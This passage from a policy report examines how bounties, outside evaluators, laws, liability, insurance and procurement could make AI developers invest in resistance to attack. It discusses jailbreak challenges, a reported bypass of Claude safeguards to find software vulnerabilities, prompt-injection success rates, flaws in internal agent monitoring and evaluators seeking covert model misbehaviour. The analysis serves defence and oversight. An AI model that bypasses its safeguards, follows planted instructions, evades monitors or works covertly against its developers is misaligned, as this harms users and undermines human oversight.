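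Four teams passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, another used what HackerOne calls a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, more than the two advertised prizes combined. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic and sells such services, says Anthropic learned from the results which parts of its defences to re-examine.

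### What a period without a winner proves

The first bounty gave weaker evidence of robustness than its 3,000 hours might suggest. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%. If each of the 183 people in the first bounty had the same chance of finding one, there was a 58% chance that none of them would.

The two challenges aren't directly comparable, because the number of questions differed and the classifiers probably did too. The Decoder (2025) describes the public demo alongside figures for the later version, which refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype.

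A bounty can also go unclaimed because someone found a jailbreak and kept it. If *n* people take part, each has a chance *s* of finding a jailbreak that qualifies, and a finder reports it with probability *r*, then

chance of no claim = (1 − sr)ⁿ

If 100 participants each have a 2% chance of finding a weakness, the chance that nobody claims the bounty is 13% if every finder reports and 37% if only half do.

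The prize affects how many people take part, how hard they work and whether they report what they find. If one person had won $15,000 in Anthropic's first bounty, the prize would have averaged at most $5 per hour of the participants' combined time, so people who charge professional rates had little financial reason to join. Even a $50,000 prize is worth only $5,000 on average to someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning it, enough to pay for 25 hours of work at $200 an hour.

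People who find weaknesses may also be able to sell them elsewhere. The head of a testing company quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* says a single unpublished software vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A jailbreak is a different product, but someone who can sell one for more than the bounty has a reason not to report it.

A bounty's rules also affect what its result shows. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty asked only for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. OpenAI's programmes are open only to people it admits, so if one ends without a winner, that shows only that a selected group didn't report one kind of jailbreak in the time allowed. The result would be more informative if the developer also published the hours spent and how many questions the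 best attempt got the model to answer.

Keeping bounty findings secret solves part of the original problem, since a developer can search hard for weaknesses without looking worse. But customers then can't tell a developer who found and fixed many weaknesses from one who barely searched, so the bounty does little to help robust products win sales.

### Legal protection for testers

Many people test models without an invitation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two voluntary commitments to these testers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect them from having their accounts closed.

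Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves. Under such a rule, a researcher who embarrasses the company depends on that company to accept that the work was done in good faith.

Meta and Anthropic therefore offered some protection in 2024, but not what the paper proposed. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that speakers at a workshop held later that year by Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers were still asking for safe harbours. In an open letter in September 2026, outside evaluators again asked for protection from retaliation. These requests suggest that strong protection had not become standard, though they don't show which companies had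 adopted parts of the proposal.

### Weaknesses that many models share

In the settled routine for ordinary software, a researcher reports a flaw to the program's maker, the maker releases a fix, and the researcher can then publish the details. This routine works badly when many companies' models have the same weakness. In Gray Swan's Arena, for example, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too. A researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed, but telling them all spreads a working attack more widely.

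Bounty rules can make it harder to warn other developers about a shared weakness. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all findings, so a participant whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to tell the rival.

Developers also can't fix most of these weaknesses completely. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, argued at the 2024 workshop that AI systems are hard to repair because they behave probabilistically and because it is difficult to pin down what harm they cause and how.

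The journalist Graham Turner reports that in 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restricted the model, then trained a new classifier that it says blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts still got through and each was independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The system passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

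In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed coordinated reporting of AI flaws, with standard report forms and a shared way to notify every affected company. This would help with weaknesses that many models share. But for a problem like the one Amazon found, an entry marked "fixed" would mean little unless it also gave the attack's success rate before and after the repair and the number of attempts allowed.

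### Less time for outside testers

Developers also invite specialist organisations to test models before release. In July 2026, some of these testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks to test a model. Testers often share one connection to the model, and the developer limits how many requests they can send.

Published dates give this account some support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had three weeks to test GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The blogger miclchen collected these figures from system cards and test reports for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. They cover different organisations doing different jobs, so they don't establish a trend.

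Giving testers less time can make a model look more robust. If a developer allows 1,000 attempts a day, a tester who wants to make 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios (8,000 in all) needs eight days. A tester with three days can make only 75 attempts per scenario, and will probably report a lower attack success rate for the same model.

### When the tested company sets the terms

Testers also depend on the companies they test, because those companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post.

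The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest evidence that this dependence affects reports. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed except what OpenAI redacted as confidential. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

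The source of testers' funding also matters. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published the September open letter. The group's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

That last condition would rule out paying evaluators only for a particular result, as a bounty does. A bounty can safely do this because the finder has to demonstrate a working attack. An evaluator's opinion that the safeguards are adequate is much harder to check, so making payment depend on the conclusion would be more likely to distort it.

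Independent funding solves only part of the problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs companies to give it access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's own standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage, and that its checks on conflicts of interest miss pending job offers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he also points to evaluators' ties to the industry through donors and former employees. These are reasons to expect bias, but not evidence that a particular report was wrong.

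### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication.

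Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The joint group seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other commercial business.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much wider access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact some information. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

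OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

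The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
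| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Details of Apollo's terms come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

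Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

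Staff may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what the company called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Software companies commonly ask for the same thing. Many AI weaknesses have no complete fix, so such a delay needs a deadline, or publication could wait indefinitely.

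Most of these evaluators will study whether models misbehave on their own, so their work may reveal little about attacks by outsiders. Faculty's agreement includes adversarial testing, but Faculty has the closest commercial ties to the company it will evaluate.

Outside testers have found weaknesses in AI companies' defences within weeks. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, in work published in March 2026. METR and Redwood staff did the same at OpenAI in a three-week exercise published that October, with similar results. Both exercises tested the monitoring of internal agents, not resistance to jailbreaks, but both developers let outsiders look for flaws and report publicly that they had found some.

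## Can laws, liability, insurance and procurement make robustness pay?

A law can fine a developer whose model is easy to attack, or make the developer compensate the people harmed. Insurers can charge less for products that withstand attack, and large buyers can reject products that don't. These measures would make developers bear some of the harm that now falls on users and third parties. As of December 2026, however, most of the relevant laws either have not taken effect or don't address how well a model resists attack.

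| Instrument | Does it cover resistance to attack? | Highest penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but only for systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Indirectly, if the weakness counts as a defect | Compensation to victims | For products placed on the market after 9 December |
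| California SB 53 | Only catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Only catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million | No, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Only if a company makes a false claim about it | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Yes |
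| White House accord | No specific test | None | Signed in September 2026, but voluntary |

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or forms part of a medical device. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do, to mean resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, and calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

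The article requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. It also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but the paragraph on benchmarks doesn't mention cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but it requires metrics only for accuracy. A provider could therefore publish a percentage for accuracy and a vague paragraph about attacks, as some developers do when they launch a model.

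*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and offers its analysis to the people writing the technical standards. The standards matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised one can presume it complies with the law. Existing standards describe methods but don't set a required level of robustness. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, describes how to use mathematical proofs to assess a neural network's robustness, but leaves that level to the user. Britain's voluntary code, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), tells developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. That instruction doesn't specify how much resistance is enough.

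The high-risk duties were due in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A commentator quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons sees the delay as recognition that the Act can't work without clear standards and guidance. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

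Article 15 also won't cover many of the products discussed so far. A general-purpose chatbot or coding agent is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product or meant for one of the uses the Act lists, so being vulnerable to attack is not enough.

### Adversarial testing of the largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must run and document adversarial tests using state-of-the-art methods. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

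Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, and sets a standard for testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with this standard, quotes the rule that testers' methods must match "the capabilities of potential misuse actors". If criminals could fine-tune the model or give it better tools, testers should too.

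The Code sets no maximum attack success rate. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same result and make different decisions. The Code also focuses on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, so a planted email that makes an agent leak one customer's files is outside its main focus.

### Three American state laws

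California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escapes control. If one planted instruction made agents steal $5,000 from each of 100,000 users, the loss would be $500 million, half the damage threshold.

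Jailbreaks can still matter under these laws, since someone might use one to get help with a weapon. The Illinois bill requires developers to describe how they assess their safeguards against catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to test resistance to jailbreaks or reach any particular level of resistance.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the bill's most significant departure from the other states' laws. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees it as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Under the bill, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents,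 but the developer may redact the published report.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own plan, as the law firm Akerman explains, and the state doesn't judge whether the model is good. An audit could therefore give legal force to a specific promise, such as Anthropic's requirement that certain classifiers be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But audits may also encourage vague plans unless customers or regulators demand numbers, because a developer that promises an attack success rate below 1% can clearly fail, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards probably can't.

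### False claims about security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive claims about any product. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that a photo or video couldn't trick its system. The settlement barred the company from making such unsupported claims. A developer could face a similar case if it advertised an agent as immune to prompt injection on the basis of a weak test.

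This power makes honest robustness figures more valuable, because competitors take a greater risk if they invent better ones. But the FTC would have a much harder case against a developer that made no claim, so a company worried about such cases could stop publishing scores.

The White House accord has a similar limit. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can sue to enforce the agreement itself. The FTC might have a deception case, though, if a signatory publicly promised an audit and then misled customers about whether it had happened.

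### How large a fine has to be

In an earlier invented example, a developer rejected a $10 million defence that would have saved it only $6 million. A fine changes that decision if

sH + qF > C

Here *sH* is the developer's share of the harm, *C* is the cost of the defence, *F* is the fine and *q* is how much the defence lowers the chance of having to pay it. The developer needs another $4 million of expected benefit, so if the defence lowers the chance of a fine by ten percentage points, the fine has to exceed $40 million.

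The Illinois fines can't reach that level for a single violation. The vendor Carahsoft confirms the maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and says that private citizens can't sue under the act. The audit rule covers only developers with revenue over $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's revenue. A company may publish a document or hire an auditor to avoid these fines, but they are too small to justify an expensive defence.

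The EU's maximum fine could be large enough to deter companies. The testing company Synack, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, gives the maximum for breaking the high-risk rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. How much this deters companies depends on whether regulators can prove a breach, which is difficult when the rules require an "appropriate" level of robustness and no standard defines it.

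### Compensation for victims

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. EU countries had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when assessing this.

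Two of the directive's rules are particularly relevant to attacks:

1. The manufacturer's liability doesn't fall because an outsider contributed to the damage. If a hacker exploits a defect in a product, the manufacturer can't reduce the victim's compensation by blaming the hacker.
2. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once Article 15 applies, a provider that ignored it could therefore find lawsuits harder to defend.

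The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial loss. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim under the directive, but they would need another law to recover money the agent took from their bank account. Many attacks on agents are aimed at money, so the directive makes developers liable for only part of the harm.

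It is also unclear what a court would count as a defect. Musser and colleagues note that experts often can't agree on what counts as a vulnerability in AI, since wearing sunglasses may fool a face recognition system without being an attack. If every agent on sale sometimes obeys planted instructions, a developer will argue that nobody was entitled to expect better. The victim could reply that the developer knew of the weakness and still gave the agent power to delete files. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, which researchers have described for years.

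The US has no equivalent federal law for AI, so victims mostly rely on state rules about negligence and defective products. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

### How an insurer could price robustness

Insurance can turn an uncertain future loss into a bill that a manager sees every year. A simple premium for attacks on an agent is

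premium = (1 + g) × N × a × ASR × L

where *N* is the number of tasks a year, *a* is the share that contain an attack, *L* is the insured loss from each success and *g* covers the insurer's expenses and profit. Take the company from the earlier example, whose agents had a 20% ASR and an expected loss of $100,000 a year. With *g* at 40%, its premium is $140,000. If a defence cuts the ASR to 5%, the premium falls to $35,000. The company then has a reason to pay up to $105,000 a year for the defence, provided the insurer believes the new figure.

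The insurer needs an adaptive test to estimate the ASR and claims data, which are scarce, to estimate *a*. A flat premium would weaken the incentive, because a company that improved its agent would pay the same while the insurer kept the savings. Insurance also covers only the policyholder's losses, so if the law doesn't make a developer pay for harm to strangers, that harm won't affect its premium.

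A harder problem for insurers is that many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that five or more companies claim that year is about 0.3%. If the companies all depend on one model and fail together, there is a 1% chance of claims totaling $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second.

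Some insurers have limited their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. An exclusion leaves companies to bear their own losses, which gives them a reason to improve their products, but it doesn't reward a robust product over a weak one.

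Insurance linked to certification encourages robustness more directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in the US, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1, which includes adversarial testing. The Canadian company Armilla also assesses AI products before arranging cover for them with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The strength of the incentive depends on how much premiums vary with test results. It would be weak if every applicant eventually got certified and paid the same premium.

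### Government buyers and CAISI's tests

Governments buy enough software to influence how developers build it. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, can test AI for government buyers. It has published work on agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed, tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, developed for the test, succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who relied on the old attacks would have greatly underestimated the danger. Repeated attempts also raised the average attack success rate on a set of particularly harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

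CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek followed in September 2025. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on the American models CAISI tested. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A purchasing department could use this kind of comparison, though CAISI designed it to compare American and Chinese models, not to help agencies choose between American suppliers.

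There is little public evidence that such results decide federal contracts. Under the White House budget office's April 2025 rules, agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, but the rules don't set a maximum ASR or require a CAISI score. In the defence policy act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against adversarial tampering. If those requirements included an adaptive test, suppliers would have to pass it to win contracts, and no regulator would need to detect a breach and impose a fine.

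A government purchasing rule could also benefit other customers, because a supplier that has made its agent robust for the government can sell the same version to others. But the supplier could instead make a special version for the government and leave its ordinary product unchanged. A contract that requires robustness results for the version sold to the public would make this harder.

### Regulatory markets

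Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments set the required outcome and let private companies compete to achieve it. Their worked example is adversarial robustness in commercial drones, where an attacker might alter what a drone's camera sees. The scheme has four steps:

1. A government agency sets a goal, such as a maximum frequency of successful attacks on drones in use.
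2. Private regulators apply for licences and show that their methods can meet the goal.
3. The law requires drone companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which they may choose and later replace.
4. The agency audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, since they would all have to meet the same goal. They could keep collections of attacks hidden from their clients and test each new model on them. They could also help with adversarial training and look for methods that need less computing or sacrifice less performance. Clark and Hadfield want to attract engineers who would otherwise work on AI itself, because governments rarely have the money or skills to keep up.

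Attack frequency is a hard goal to measure, however. Suppose one regulator's clients make two million flights and record two successful attacks. If another regulator's true rate were twice as high, its clients would average four attacks over the same number of flights, but would still record two or fewer about 24% of the time. Unnoticed attacks would not be counted. The agency would also need its own tests, and Clark and Hadfield suggest audits and attack contests between regulators.

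A larger danger is that regulators compete for clients by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield give the example of credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate and gave high ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. They also cite research on an agency that damaged its reputation through errors and recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. A private robustness regulator would have the same incentive to be lenient unless the government could detect weak testing and was willing to withdraw the regulator's licence.

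Clark and Hadfield find a more hopeful example in medical devices. Five countries accept a single audit by an approved private auditor, and officials watch some of the audits to check the auditors' work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This shows that a market for such audits can grow quickly, but they say it was too early to tell how well the audits worked.

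The scheme also needs enough clients to support several regulators, so it could suit drones or customer service agents, which many companies make, better than the most capable general-purpose models. Only 5 to 15 providers fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk. A regulator with so few potential clients might not survive losing two, so it would have a strong reason to please its clients. Illinois has adopted one part of the idea, in which the developer hires and pays a private auditor, but the government doesn't set an outcome for the auditor to enforce.

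### Fixed scores or testing duties

Any legal limit on ASR invites developers to work on the test instead of the danger. Clark and Hadfield point to the emissions scandal in which cars detected an official test and changed their performance to pass it. (They name Volvo, but the article they cite is about Volkswagen.)

Laws change more slowly than attacks do. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems won't apply until at least December 2027. A leading prompt injection benchmark still separated the best models about seven months before Anthropic dropped it. A required score written into the Act in 2024 would probably have been obsolete before anyone had to meet it.

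Lawmakers can instead specify how developers must test, as the EU's Code does when it asks for methods that match likely attackers. Such a duty becomes stricter as attacks improve, without any change to the law. It also limits developers' freedom to choose an easy test. If a law had required an attack success rate below 50% but let the developer choose the number of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed with ten attempts (33.6%) and failed with a hundred (63.0%).

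Requirements to test can also fail. Clark and Hadfield describe how the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing staff do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. Government investigators found in 2015 that the agency focused its oversight on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of the systems most important for safety. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff but had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An AI developer could likewise document every step of an adversarial test that had little chance of finding a weakness. If the developer alone decides what risk is acceptable, it could also run an excellent test, find that most attacks succeed and release the model anyway.

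A workable rule would therefore need a testing process and a limit on the ASR. The law could require an outside team with full knowledge of the finished product's defences to attack it with new attacks, within a stated budget, and report the ASR at several numbers of attempts. An agency could set the limit for each use and revise it every year, with a lower limit for an agent that makes payments than for one that only summarises articles. Developers would know in advance how testers would judge them, but not which attacks they would face.

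The agency would need staff who can tell a serious attack from a token one. Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments provide test beds or enable audits, as well as writing standards. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people, and wanted its hiring and pay for technical experts to be more like those of Britain's AISI. Without such staff, the agency would have to rely on the developer's own account of whether the test was hard enough.
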